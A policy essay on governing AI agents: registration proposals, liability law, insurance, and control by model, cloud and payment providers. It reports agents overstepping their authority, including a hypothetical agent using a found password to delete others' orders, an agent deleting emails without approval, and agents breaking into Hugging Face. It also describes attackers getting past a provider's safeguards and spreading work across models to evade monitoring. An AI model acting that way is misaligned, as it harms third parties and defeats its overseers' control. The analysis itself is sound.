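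Other scholars object to the idea of a company run by software. Lynn LoPucki has argued for banning such companies because they would mostly be useful for crime. Shruti Rajagopalan, in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), argues that the law has granted legal personality to things that are not human for two thousand years, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but has always worked through human officeholders whom it could find, question, prosecute and replace. An A-corp has a human owner, which meets part of this objection. However, an owner who left every decision to software may be unable to explain to a court why the A-corp acted as it did.

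Arbel and colleagues' account of privacy is not entirely consistent. They compare an A-corp's credential to a credit card, because the shop sees a valid number but the holder's name is not disclosed unless a legal process requires it. But they also want changes of ownership to go on public record, as with land, and if anyone can look up the owner there, the credential protects very little privacy.

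The case for thick identity will be stronger if agents come to run businesses for years with little human involvement. Thick identity adds little for the trader, who sets the spending limits and can switch everything off.

### Werbach's three tiers

In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) starts from a more immediate problem, which he calls an accountability gap. Agents can already make contracts and payments, but contract and tort law can work only if somebody can identify who is responsible, trace what caused a loss and establish what authority the agent had. For financial or risky activities, there must also be money to pay claims and a way to settle disputes.

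He proposes a register with three levels. *Basic* registration gives an agent a unique identifier, so that courts and authorities can see that it exists. *Standard* registration makes it a recognised legal object with defined attributes and gives the people behind it legal protections, with limited liability as an incentive. *Full* registration requires a surety bond, which guarantees that money will be available if the agent causes a loss, and a contract, written for both people and software, that sets out how to resolve disputes.

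The trader could give her price agents basic registration, since they only read web pages, and pay for a bond for the four agents that buy stock. This is more proportionate than treating all 40 alike. It also makes it easier to decide what counts as one agent, because in Werbach's proposal registration creates the legal object, much as registering a company creates the company. The person registering would then presumably decide whether one entry covers a single program or a group. However, an operator could draw the boundary so that the agent most likely to cause trouble had the fewest assets behind it. Werbach's proposal keeps the power to disregard limited liability as a safeguard.

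Werbach would run the register on a blockchain, a shared database that no single party controls. Arbel and colleagues see no need for one, because ordinary keys and permissions already protect email accounts and bank transfers, and because the register's purpose is to let the state govern agents.

Their more important disagreement is over whether registration can be voluntary. Werbach expects his register to support an insurance market and to sustain itself without government mandates. Arbel and colleagues think voluntary registration will fail. A pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car had no say in whether it was registered. Dishonest agents can lie about their status, buyers of illegal goods prefer sellers who leave no trace, and even an honest business may not want to know whom it is dealing with. Arbel and colleagues would eventually require agents to register before taking significant public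 actions, and require businesses to check that they have.

Arbel and colleagues are more convincing on this point. Werbach's incentives may attract operators who want customers to trust them, but the operator of MJ Rathbun was not looking for customers. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) also propose registering AI systems as legal objects tied to identified persons. They list participants who stay outside the framework as one of its limits.

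### The AI AGENT Act

The most detailed legislative proposal is the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Senator Mark Warner of Virginia published on June 29, 2026. Its main purpose is to promote competition. Users of large online platforms would gain the right to choose an agent to act for them there, and each platform would have to provide an interface that such agents can use on fair terms. Registration would be required to use that interface.

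The draft calls these agents *custodial user agents*. The announcement from Warner's office describes a registry of "trusted, secure AI agents" (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026), but the draft itself registers providers. It defines a provider as anyone who "operates or offers" one or more of these agents, so the definition covers both agent providers and operators. A provider needs only one registration, whether it has 40 agents or 400.

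A provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, before any of its agents used a large platform's interface. The FTC could accept *self-attestation*, in which the provider declares that it meets the requirements. The FTC or an independent certification body would then have 180 days to evaluate the registration. The draft is unclear on whether the agent may use the interface in the meantime.

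The FTC would presume that a certified provider had complied unless someone proved otherwise. To keep certifiers independent, the FTC could not recognise a certifier if a single provider or platform owned it, controlled it or supplied most of its revenue.

Each agent would have duties that the user could not sign away:

- **Loyalty.** It must not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user foreseeable harm or act against the user's directions. It may not use the user's data for advertising.
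- **Care.** It must protect the user's data and act as carefully as a prudent person would.
- **Records.** It must record its actions in real time and show the user the records on request.
- **Delegation.** It may not pass its authority to an agent that another company operates unless the user has specifically agreed and that agent has the same duties.

The FTC could deregister a provider for breaches, and a platform could refuse agents that repeatedly helped with fraud or whose provider had not registered. The draft counts each affected user as a separate violation, so at the current maximum of more than $50,000 per violation, a breach that affected 100,000 users could in theory lead to a fine of $5 billion.

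Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, doubts that the technology is ready. She points out that developers can't yet provide reliable records of why an agent did something, and that in systems with several agents it may be impossible to trace a bad result to the one responsible. The draft requires only records of actions, which the program that runs an agent can save fairly easily. Her criticism applies more to the duty of loyalty. If a shopping agent buys a more expensive pair of headphones, a list of its clicks will not show whether it was serving the seller or had misjudged what the user wanted.

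Warner introduced the bill, S. 5051, on July 21, the day OpenAI reported that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The U.S. Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine later described it as still pending there, and no vote seems to have followed. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends on January 3, 2027.

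### Forty agents under the draft

Suppose the trader opens a branch in Virginia and does some of her business on a marketplace with 80 million US customers. The draft covers platforms with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers in any month of the past year, so it covers this marketplace.

She would count as a provider even though she built her agents herself and runs them only for her own business, because the draft includes "a user who operates a custodial user agent on the user's own behalf". Even a person with one home-made shopping agent would have to register with the FTC before using the marketplace's interface. That person would also owe themselves a provider's duties, including ensuring that the agent is loyal to its user and keeping records to show the user on request.

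This looks like a drafting oversight, although there is a reason to register people who run their own agents. If they were exempt, a fraudster could claim to be one of them. Davis Wright Tremaine reads the bill as assuming that consumers will get their agents from other companies, and most of the duties make sense only in that case. Congress could keep the registration requirement for people who run their own agents and drop the duties they would owe to themselves.

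Her ten listing agents would need to use the interface to change her offers on the marketplace, and a buying agent would need it to order stock there. The draft does not apply if the same buying agent orders from a wholesaler with 3,000 customers. The 16 price agents could probably keep reading public pages. Federal duties would apply to only some of her agents' actions, even though the agents and their software would be the same throughout.

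It is unclear how the limits on delegation would affect her sub-agents. The draft forbids an agent from transferring authority to "any other entity, agent, or artificial intelligence system operated by another entity" without permission. If "operated by another entity" applies to the whole list, her lead agent can pass work to her other 39 freely. If it applies only to "artificial intelligence system", she has to authorise each handover between her own agents. The first reading is more sensible, but the wording allows both.

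Registering the provider rather than the agent also widens the penalty. If one listing agent repeatedly broke the rules, the FTC could deregister the trader, and all her agents would lose access to the interface. This gives her a good reason to supervise the worst of them. The penalty is harsher when the provider is a company with 100,000 customers, who could all lose their agents because of a fault that affected only a few.

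The bigger gap is harm to other people. The duties of loyalty protect the user, so an agent could help its user defraud strangers without breaching them. A platform could shut out an agent that repeatedly facilitated fraud, but the draft gives the victims no claim of their own. It leaves harms to businesses and the government to a working group of federal agencies, which would develop proposals.

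### How the United States registered drones

Since December 2015, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has required owners to register most small drones. What counts as one registration depends on how the drone is used. Someone who flies for fun registers once, pays $5 for three years and puts the same number on every drone they own. Someone who flies commercially registers each drone, at $5 apiece. Drones under 0.55 pounds (250 grams) are exempt if flown only for recreation.

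If agents followed the recreational rule, the trader would pay $5 for all 40. Under the commercial rule, she would pay $200, plus $2,000 on the Friday when one of them made 400 copies. A commercial drone operator can accept registering each drone separately because buying another one costs hundreds of dollars anyway. Copying an agent costs almost nothing, so the fee and the form would quickly become the main burden.

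Nearly 300,000 drone owners registered in the first 30 days, when the FAA refunded the fee, and about 616,000 had registered after a year. It is harder to tell how many ignored the rule. The FAA had expected Americans to buy 1.6 million small drones in 2015 alone. If each registered owner had 1.5 drones, which is only a guess, they would have owned 924,000 in total, or 58% of that year's expected sales. This is not a compliance rate, because some of the other drones were toys too light to require registration, but it suggests that many owners never registered.

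The count also fell later. Nearly 990,000 recreational owners had registered by the end of 2019, but in October 2024 the FAA listed only about 388,000 recreational registrations, along with some 397,000 commercial drones. Registrations expire, so the drop includes both people who gave up flying and people who forgot to renew. Manufacturers also adapted to the rule. In 2019 the Chinese company DJI launched a drone that weighed 249 grams, one gram under the limit. Operators of agents could likewise stay under a threshold, for example by splitting one business among several accounts.

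In May 2017 a federal appeals court struck down the FAA's registration requirement for recreational drone owners because Congress had forbidden the agency to make new rules on model aircraft. The FAA offered refunds to people who had registered. Congress restored the requirement that December.

A number on the side of a drone is of little use to someone who sees it flying overhead, so the FAA later added Remote ID, a radio signal that broadcasts the drone's identity, its position, and the location of its controls or take-off point. The FAA began fully enforcing Remote ID in March 2024. Recreational owners kept their single registration but now had to list the serial numbers of the drones that broadcast. The FAA had registered owners first and added details of individual aircraft once it had a use for them, and the same order would be sensible for agents.

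### What registration would cost and whom it would miss

For an honest individual, the burden of registering depends much more on the duties than on the form. A form like the FAA's takes a few minutes, but certification could be expensive. If it cost $20,000, a provider with a million users would pay two cents per user, while the trader would pay almost as much as she spends in four months running all 40 agents with Fable 5.2. She could self-attest instead, but she would not get the legal presumption that certified competitors would have.

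This could work against the bill's own purpose. According to a summary of the draft from the Office of Senator Mark Warner, its sponsor wants start-ups to compete with the biggest technology companies on equal terms. The interface would help them, since a platform could no longer admit its own shopping agent and lock out everyone else's. But platforms would set security standards for access, and could turn an agent away while its provider tried to meet them. The provider could appeal to the FTC, but waiting for the result would be harder for a company with three employees than for Amazon. Goodman notes that the EU has had trouble enforcing similar access rules against Apple and Meta under its Digital Markets Act. The draft would probably still increase competition, provided that self-attestation remains a real alternative to certification.

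The FTC's workload depends on how many people register. If 17,000 providers applied at once and each evaluation took two hours, the agency would need about 33 full-time reviewers to finish within 180 days. If it received as many applications as the drone register had entries in 2024, it would need about 1,530 reviewers, more than its entire staff of roughly 1,300 that year. Certification bodies could take some of the work, but for most individuals the FTC would have to accept the declaration and check only a sample. Requiring people who run agents only for themselves to register, but not to be evaluated, would reduce the load considerably.

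Goodman also raises a political concern. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court upheld the president's authority to fire the commissioners of independent agencies, which makes the FTC less independent. Removal from the register can put a provider out of business, and a president could now press the commissioners to remove a company he disliked. Clear grounds for deregistration and a quick appeal to a court would limit the danger.

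Determined offenders would mostly avoid the register. The draft bill does not require agents to use the new interface, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it does not address agents that control a user's browser and visit a platform as if they were that user. An operator trying to deceive people on a marketplace could use such an agent without ever contacting the FTC.

Even so, a register may make offenders easier to exclude. Once honest agents have their own access route, a platform can be more suspicious of any automated traffic it detects on the ordinary one.

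When registration fails, commercial records may still identify an owner. In September 2017, while the registration requirement for recreational owners was suspended, a drone hit an Army helicopter near Staten Island. Investigators found a piece of the drone with a serial number and traced the owner through the manufacturer's records. An AI agent has no physical parts to recover, but payment records may identify its operator.

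## Who pays when an agent causes harm

Knowing who ran an agent does not settle who pays for the harm it caused. Suppose one of the trader's buying agents orders 2,000 pairs of headphones instead of 20 from a wholesaler in California. Another, trying to speed up a late delivery, finds a password in an old email, logs into the wholesaler's system and deletes other customers' orders so that the trader's order moves up the queue. The wholesaler loses $200,000. The trader neither asked for this nor foresaw it, and her company has $5,000.

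Contract law determines whether she must pay for the 2,000 pairs. Tort law, which covers harm outside contracts, determines whether she must compensate the wholesaler for the deleted orders. Even if the wholesaler wins both claims, he may not get the money.

### Contracts that nobody read

American law had rules for orders like this long before people could rent AI agents. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model law on electronic contracts, and the law firm Proskauer lists New York as the only state that has not adopted it. It defines an *electronic agent* as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start an action or respond to a message without a person reviewing it. Both an old reordering script and an AI agent fit that definition. The central rule, as enacted by the Massachusetts General Court in *Section 14*, is that two such programs can form a contract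 even if nobody knew what they were doing or read the terms.

The trader may therefore owe the wholesaler for 2,000 pairs. The E-SIGN Act, a federal law from 2000, also recognises contracts that electronic agents make, but only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound", as TinyFish, a web-agent company, points out. That condition would help the trader if a thief had placed the order with a stolen key, but much less if she gave the agent her account and payment card herself.

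She has some possible defenses. If the agent's credential showed a limit of $1,000 per order, the wholesaler can hardly claim he believed the agent had authority to spend $100,000. Courts may also release a buyer from an obvious mistake that the seller noticed or should have noticed. A wholesaler who has sold her 20 pairs a month for two years should probably have noticed this one.

According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, the model law lets an individual cancel an automated transaction if there was no opportunity to prevent or correct an error, and companies cannot use their terms of service to get around this. This is one reason many shopping agents ask for confirmation before they pay. But the rule covers errors an individual makes when dealing with someone else's electronic agent. It is uncertain whether a court would apply it when the buyer's own agent made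 the mistake, or when the buyer is a company.

Banks are also trying to settle in advance who pays. On October 13, 2026, JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any resulting losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026).

The best-known decision holding a firm responsible for what its software said is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims tribunal in Canada. In November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, who was booking flights after a grandmother's death, that customers could buy a full-price ticket and apply for a bereavement discount within 90 days. A linked page on the same website ruled out applications after travel. The airline refused the discount and argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal member interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was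 a separate legal entity, called it "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

The tribunal held Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, a tort, because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. It did not find that the chatbot had made a contract. The decision does not bind American courts, and the chatbot only gave information. Still, the decision suggests that a firm will have trouble blaming its own software, especially when a customer had no reason to doubt the information.

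### Fault for an act that nobody ordered

The wholesaler could sue the trader for *negligence*. He would have to show that she owed him a duty of care, that she did not take reasonable care and that this caused his loss. American courts sometimes judge whether care was reasonable by comparing the cost of a precaution with the size of the harm it would prevent multiplied by the chance of that harm.

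Having a person check an agent's action costs about 17 cents, by the earlier estimate. If one action in 500,000 causes a $200,000 loss, each check prevents 40 cents of expected harm, so she should have checked. At one in five million, a check prevents only four cents of harm, and it was reasonable to skip it. Nobody knows the right figure for a shop like hers, so a court would have to guess. Cheaper precautions are easier to judge. She could have kept the agent out of her old email or limited the websites it could log into, at almost no cost, and a court might well find her negligent for doing neither.

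She would reply that no reasonable person could have foreseen the deletion, but this argument is getting weaker. *Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026) describes an AI security researcher at Meta who told an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete and wait for her approval. The agent deleted them without waiting. The paper also cites a UK AI Security Institute report in which agents took unauthorised actions in 19 of 122 test cases, including attempts to deceive real people. An operator may not be able to predict the exact act, but it is becoming hard to claim that nobody could have expected an agent to exceed its instructions.

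Under *strict liability*, the wholesaler would not have to prove that the trader was careless. American law applies it to a few unusually dangerous activities, such as blasting, and to makers of defective products. Applying it to agents would avoid the argument about foresight, but a legislature or court would have to decide which uses are dangerous enough. Sixteen agents that only read prices are not dangerous in the way that blasting is. An agent with access to other companies' systems might be, though the trader did not know that hers had such access. Strict liability for every agent would be simpler, but careful operators would have to pay for harm that they could not reasonably have prevented.

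The law on human agents offers a third approach. An employer generally has to pay for wrongs that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer was careful and had forbidden the act. The trader would probably be liable if an employee of hers had deleted the orders because he wanted to speed up a delivery, but probably not if he had done it out of a private grudge.

An employer's liability for its employees is the closest match to what happened, but it fits imperfectly in two ways. An employer is liable only if the employee committed a wrong, and software has no legal duties to breach. Software also has no private life to distinguish from its job, so a court would need another way to decide which acts belong to the task. A court could ask whether a human employee would have been liable for the same act and, if so, hold the operator liable. That seems fairer to victims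 than requiring them to prove what the trader should have foreseen, but it would be new law in most places. When a technician or an agent provider is also involved, the many-hands problem returns, and *Governing AI Agents* (Mohanty, 2026) finds no settled framework for dividing liability among them.

### What California's AB 316 changes

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue in defence that the AI caused it autonomously. The law has no threshold for computation or revenue, so it applies equally to the trader and to OpenAI.

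Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) calls AB 316 "a simple but powerful guardrail". The bill is simple, but its power depends on whether the defence it bars, that the AI caused the harm autonomously, would otherwise have worked. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's June analysis, *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), found no defendant who had succeeded with that defence and cited Air Canada as one who had failed. The analysis also notes that plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case.

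The California Chamber of Commerce and the industry group TechNet feared that the bill would prevent defendants from presenting any evidence about how an AI behaved. The final text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, allows evidence on causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. The trader therefore can't use the defense that the agent acted on its own, but she can use much of the same evidence to argue that she couldn't have foreseen what it would do. She can also point out that the wholesaler sent a working password by email. If a jury found him 30% at fault, his $200,000 claim would fall to $140,000.

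AB 316 is still useful because it saves victims from years of litigation over whether a defendant can blame the software. But it does not make the trader liable if she took reasonable care, and it does not add to her $5,000.

### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union is extending strict liability to software. *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) treats software, including AI, as a product and its developer as a manufacturer. A manufacturer must pay for harm caused by a defect even if it was careful. If a product is designed so that it can develop unexpected behaviour, the manufacturer is liable for any harm that behaviour causes, even if nobody foresaw the act.

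Several companies can be liable for the same damage. If a defective model makes an agent defective, the victim can claim against the makers of both. A firm that sells another company's agent under its own name counts as a manufacturer, as does one that substantially modifies an agent and puts it back into use. Developers who supply open-source software outside a commercial activity are exempt, but a manufacturer who builds that software into a commercial product is liable for defects in the software. The trader assembled her agents from a free program and uses them in her business, so she could well count as their manufacturer.

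The directive covers a much narrower range of losses. It compensates only natural persons, for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and destruction of private data. If one of her customer-service agents connected to a customer's laptop to update his headphones and wiped his family photographs, he could claim, unless he could restore them free of charge from a backup. The wholesaler could not claim, because he lost business data. A customer who paid too much because of a misleading listing could not claim either, because the directive does not cover purely financial loss. Most of the harm a shop's agents are likely to do is financial, so the new rules will affect the trader less than the broad definition of a product suggests.

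Member states have until December 9, 2026 to put the directive into national law. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 8. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) found in late summer that Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished and 12 other countries had prepared drafts. Ireland, where the trader is based, had taken initial steps but not published a draft. Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026) reported that five days before the deadline, Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament. Victims generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company, so the old rules will last longer in countries that miss the deadline.

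The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022, which would have made fault easier to prove in some AI cases, but withdrew it in 2025. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the European Parliament, about the gaps this left. When Parliament debated the subject in October 2026, Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules, while a leading centre-right member said the AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The AI Act is a poor substitute for new liability rules in this case because it places few duties on the trader and gives the wholesaler no compensation.

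### Why a small operator has less to lose

Liability is also supposed to prevent harm by making carelessness expensive. For an operator whom the law would hold fully liable, the expected payment after a harm is

chance of being identified × the smaller of the harm and the operator's assets.

The harm here is $200,000 and the trader's company has $5,000. If the wholesaler has a 10% chance of identifying her, the expected payment is 0.1 × $5,000 = $500, or 0.25% of the harm. A large company that had a 95% chance of being identified and could pay in full would expect to pay $190,000 for the same act.

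Suppose she has to post a $50,000 bond and better tracing raises the chance of identifying her to 80%. The most she can pay rises to $55,000, and her expected payment rises to $44,000.

| Chance of identification | Company's $5,000 only | With a $50,000 bond as well |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $500 | $5,500 |
| 80% | $4,000 | $44,000 |

Better tracing and the bond multiply each other's effect. Suppose such a harm has a 5% chance of happening each year, and a monthly check of the agents' permissions would prevent it. The check costs her $1,000 a year and saves other people an expected $10,000. With neither measure, it saves her only $25 in expected payments, so she has no financial reason to do it. Better tracing alone raises her saving to $200 and the bond alone raises it to $275, still less than the check costs. With both, she saves $2,200, which is more than the cost.

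Higher damages would not have this effect. A court can triple the award to $600,000, but a company with $5,000 can still pay only $5,000. Lawyers call such a defendant *judgment-proof*.

The formula leaves out losses that may make small operators more careful. The trader could lose her livelihood along with the $5,000, and if she had not formed a company, a court could also seize her savings and home. An operator who sets up an empty company under a borrowed name risks neither a livelihood nor personal assets.

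### Insurance, bonds and liability for providers

A legislature could require operators to have money available, or it could make richer companies liable in their place.

| Remedy | Who bears the cost | Who could price the risk | Effect on small firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory insurance | Operators, through premiums | Insurers, once they have claims data | An annual premium, and no agents if every insurer refuses |
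| Bonds | Operators, through a deposit or fee | Bond companies, mostly from the operator's finances | Hardest on firms with little money or credit |
| Liability for agent providers | Agent providers, then their customers | Agent providers, from their customers' records | Dearer products with tighter limits |
| Liability for model providers | Model providers, then everyone who pays for their models | Model providers, without seeing every tool and permission | Slightly higher prices and more refused uses |

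*Compulsory insurance* already works this way for cars. Suppose a policy covers up to $50,000, every claim reaches that limit, and insurers spend 60% of premiums on claims. If one operator in 1,000 causes such a loss each year, the annual premium is about $83. If one in 50 does, it is about $1,667, slightly more than the trader pays to run all 40 agents on Kimi for a month. She could accept the first premium, but the second might persuade her to go without agents or without insurance. Insurers don't yet have enough claims history to tell which loss rate is closer to the real one.

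Insurance also weakens operators' incentive to be careful, because the insurer pays for the damage. To restore that incentive, the insurer has to charge careless operators more or make them pay part of each claim. Operators' policies also pay nothing to victims of agents that nobody can trace. Many countries compensate victims of untraced drivers from a fund that other motorists pay for, and a small levy on agent insurance could pay for a similar fund.

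A *bond* creates a stronger incentive if the trader deposits the $50,000 herself, but she has only $5,000. She would have to pay a bond company to guarantee the amount, which would cost $1,500 a year at an assumed fee of 3%. The bond company would pay the wholesaler and then try to recover the money from her, so it would mainly check whether she can repay it, not how well she supervises her agents. The $44,000 would then be the wholesaler's expected compensation, while her own expected loss would be much closer to $4,000 plus the fee. Bonds of this kind protect victims better than they deter operators. They make most sense for agents that handle other people's money, which is roughly where Werbach's top tier of registration would require them.

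Making *agent providers* liable puts the cost on companies that can reduce the risk. A provider can see how thousands of customers use its product, change unsafe default settings and switch off a faulty tool for everyone. If it has 100,000 business customers and one in 1,000 causes a $50,000 loss each year, it pays $5 million a year, or about $4 a month per customer. A provider with three employees and 200 customers would expect one such loss every five years, but that loss could ruin it, so it would need insurance too. Providers currently try to avoid this liability. The Future of Privacy Forum describes contracts that leave users responsible for purchases, although courts may refuse to enforce the most one-sided terms.

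Genasci Smith and colleagues would instead give agent and model providers a duty of loyalty to their users, but that duty, like the similar one in Warner's bill, would do nothing for the wholesaler. Agent provider liability also does little about agents that operators assemble themselves. If the law treats the trader as her own provider, she is liable again but has only the same $5,000 to pay with.

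*Model providers* have the most money, and they could spread the cost of harm over every task, adding little to each. If the trader's agents complete 146,000 tasks a year and cause an expected $50 of harm, Kimi's price per task would rise by about 0.3%, or by about 5% if the expected harm were $1,000. But a provider would struggle to charge careful operators less, because it may not know what an agent can reach or who approves its actions. It might also refuse risky work altogether. Developers of open-weight models receive no fee when someone runs their models at home, so they would have to bear unlimited risk or stop releasing models.

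Holding model providers liable makes more sense when the harm comes from what the model itself can do. Stanciuc reports that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. The wholesaler's loss falls somewhere in between, since the model used the password but the trader had left it where the agent could access it. For ordinary mistakes, it would probably work best to make agent providers liable for the products they sell and to require insurance from people who build agents that can spend money or change other people's records. Agents that only read public pages could stay exempt, in which case the trader would not have to pay premiums for 16 of her 40 agents.

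### What operators could buy in 2026

An ordinary business insurance policy may no longer cover harm from AI. In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for injury and property damage arising from generative AI, according to the law firm Fenwick. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reported in July that more insurers were asking state regulators for permission to use such exclusions. Fenwick compares this to the early years of cyber insurance, when insurers removed cyber risk from general policies and then sold separate policies for it.

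Insurers are starting to offer separate AI policies. In March 2026, HSB, part of the reinsurer Munich Re, announced AI liability cover for small and medium-sized firms. The cover can pay for bodily injury, property damage and claims over AI-generated advertising. At launch it still needed regulators' approval, and firms could get it only as an addition to policies from HSB's partner insurers (Coverager's *HSB introduces AI liability insurance for small businesses*).

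Cowbell, an American insurer, announced a policy in November that fits an operator like the trader more closely. It covers incidents in which an agent exceeds its authority or acts without a required approval, and can pay for both the firm's own losses and claims by others. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) gives one of the company's examples, in which an agent pays a supplier for cancelled orders without human sign-off and the supplier later goes into liquidation. Cowbell bases its assessment partly on how well a firm can observe its agents, how much authority they have and what controls it has in place. These are the right things to assess, but the launch reports mention no premium. *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (Insurance Journal, 2026) gives January 1, 2027 as the first date the policy would be available. Coverage for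 the wholesaler's deleted orders could depend on whether lost data count as property damage.

Certification is further along, though mainly for companies that make agents. The start-up AIUC combines the AIUC-1 standard, independent audits designed to make an agent fail, and insurance priced according to the agent's safety (Fortune, 2025). ElevenLabs, which sells voice agents, has obtained the certification and says insurance can now cover risks such as an agent giving a customer wrong information. The trader could benefit from choosing a certified product, but an audit of her own 40 agents would probably cost more than it was worth.

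Another start-up, Harbor, raised $10 million in October 2026 to monitor every agent that a company runs, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk (Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026)). If that works, the insurer would have the records to set a fair price, and it would have a financial reason to stop an agent from using a password it had found in an old email. But the trader would have to let another company watch everything her agents do.

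## Control by the companies agents depend on

An insurer like Harbor can watch only the agents of operators who sign up. But nearly every agent depends on other companies for a model to choose its steps, a computer to run on, a way to pay, and access to websites. If those companies refused dangerous agents, a regulator would not have to find every operator. The 33.2 specialists that Germany planned would need more than eleven years to inspect 17,000 operators once. If they supervised ten of those companies instead, they could spend about 730 working days a year on each.

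Control by an intermediary works only if an operator can't easily do without it, and if the intermediary can recognise a harmful agent and has a reason to refuse to serve it.

### Model providers

The provider of a rented model sees more of what an agent is trying to do than any other intermediary. The trader's program sends the full history back in every round, so the provider receives nearly everything about a task. It can read the goal, the text of the web pages and the request to pay an invoice before her program carries it out. It can refuse the request or close her account.

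In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent against about 30 organisations. The attackers had split the work into small tasks that looked harmless, and had told the model that it was working for a security firm. Anthropic noticed the campaign in September and banned accounts over the following ten days as it identified them, but by then the group had broken into a few of its targets. Monitoring did stop the campaign, whereas a group running its own model would have had no provider watching it.

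A provider can read a request without knowing whether the customer is entitled to make it. When a trader's agent logs in to a wholesaler's system, the request looks the same whether the password is hers or the agent found it in an old email. Some business customers also have contracts under which the provider does not keep their requests. If a cloud company hosts the model, the model's developer may never see the requests.

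An operator can also divide the work among providers. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models so that no company saw everything. A fraudster sending fake invoices could have one agent use Claude to list a firm's suppliers, another use GPT to draft a polite payment reminder, and a third use Kimi to insert new bank details. The first two providers would see ordinary office work. Providers could tell each other about suspicious accounts, but that would mean sharing information about customers who had done nothing wrong.

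When an operator runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no provider can see or refuse the agent's requests. Switching to an open-weight model can also save money. By the earlier estimate, a task on rented Kimi costs 30% of what it costs on Fable 5.2. But an operator who wants one of the largest open-weight models usually still has to rent it from a provider.

### Cloud hosts

A cloud host knows who pays for a machine, how heavily the machine is used and which network addresses it contacts. The host can switch the machine off within minutes, which is useful in an emergency. But it does not normally inspect what its customers' programs do, and encryption hides the content of most of their web traffic. The trader's 40 agents would look to a host like one small machine making many web requests, much like an ordinary price-comparison site.

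In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report when those customers train very large models. Identity checks would help trace an agent, but the reports would cover training runs that small operators could never afford. If a host closes an operator's account, the operator can copy the agents' files to a host in another country, or run the agents at home if they use a rented model or a small open-weight one.

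### How an agent gets permission to spend

Payment companies see less than model providers but can enforce a limit more reliably. In April 2025, Visa and Mastercard both announced payment tokens for agents. A token in this sense is a substitute card number, unrelated to the units of text in which model providers bill. Details differ between services, but a purchase by one of the trader's buying agents could work like this:

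1. She registers her card and proves to her bank that it is hers, for example by approving a request in her banking app.
2. The card network issues a token for this one agent, so the agent never holds the real card number.
3. She sets the limits and signs them: €1,000 per order, €2,000 per day, only at wholesalers, until Friday. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, published in September 2025, calls a signed instruction of this kind a *mandate*.
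4. The agent chooses 20 pairs of headphones at €45 each, and its program sends the token to the wholesaler with the order.
5. The wholesaler's bank asks the trader's bank, through the card network, to approve €900. The company that keeps the running total checks the amount against her limits and adds it to the day's spending.
6. If something goes wrong, she cancels the token and keeps her card.

A second order for €900 brings the day's total to €1,800. A third would bring it to €2,700, which is over the daily limit, so the payment company refuses it even if each order goes to a different wholesaler. The limit would stop the thief in the earlier example, who spread orders over ten wholesalers. It also works whatever a malicious web page causes the model to do.

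The cap limits the size of a mistake but doesn't prevent every kind. A card network normally receives the seller, the amount and the time, but no list of items, so a €900 payment for the wrong headphones goes through. If the trader gives the agent tokens from three payment companies that don't share totals, the agent can spend €6,000 a day. Many wholesalers also deliver first and send an invoice later. The cap would not apply to an order for 2,000 pairs on 30 days' credit until payment, long after the goods had arrived.

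More importantly, only four of her 40 agents spend money. If an agent defames someone or writes misleading listings, a payment company has no transaction to refuse, except perhaps the operator's monthly payment for the model.

Agents can avoid banks by using cryptocurrency. Fodouop and Ndiaye (2025), in *The AI Agent Revolution in Crypto*, point out that banks partly make up for the lack of rules on agents because they must identify their customers. Decentralised finance, which runs on shared programs that anyone can use, often has no such check. An agent can own a wallet and create further agents, until nobody can find the person who started the first. There may also be no company to give orders to. In a 2024 case about Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where cryptocurrency came from, a US appeals court held that the Treasury could not blacklist programs that nobody controls or can change.

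Fodouop and Ndiaye cite an estimate of 10,000 crypto agents at the end of 2024 and a forecast of more than a million by the end of 2025. Both figures come from VanEck, which sells cryptocurrency funds, so they are weak evidence of how common this route is. Cryptocurrency is also a limited way for anyone buying headphones to avoid the companies agents depend on, because few wholesalers accept it and an exchange that converts it into euros usually has to check the customer's identity.

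### Websites

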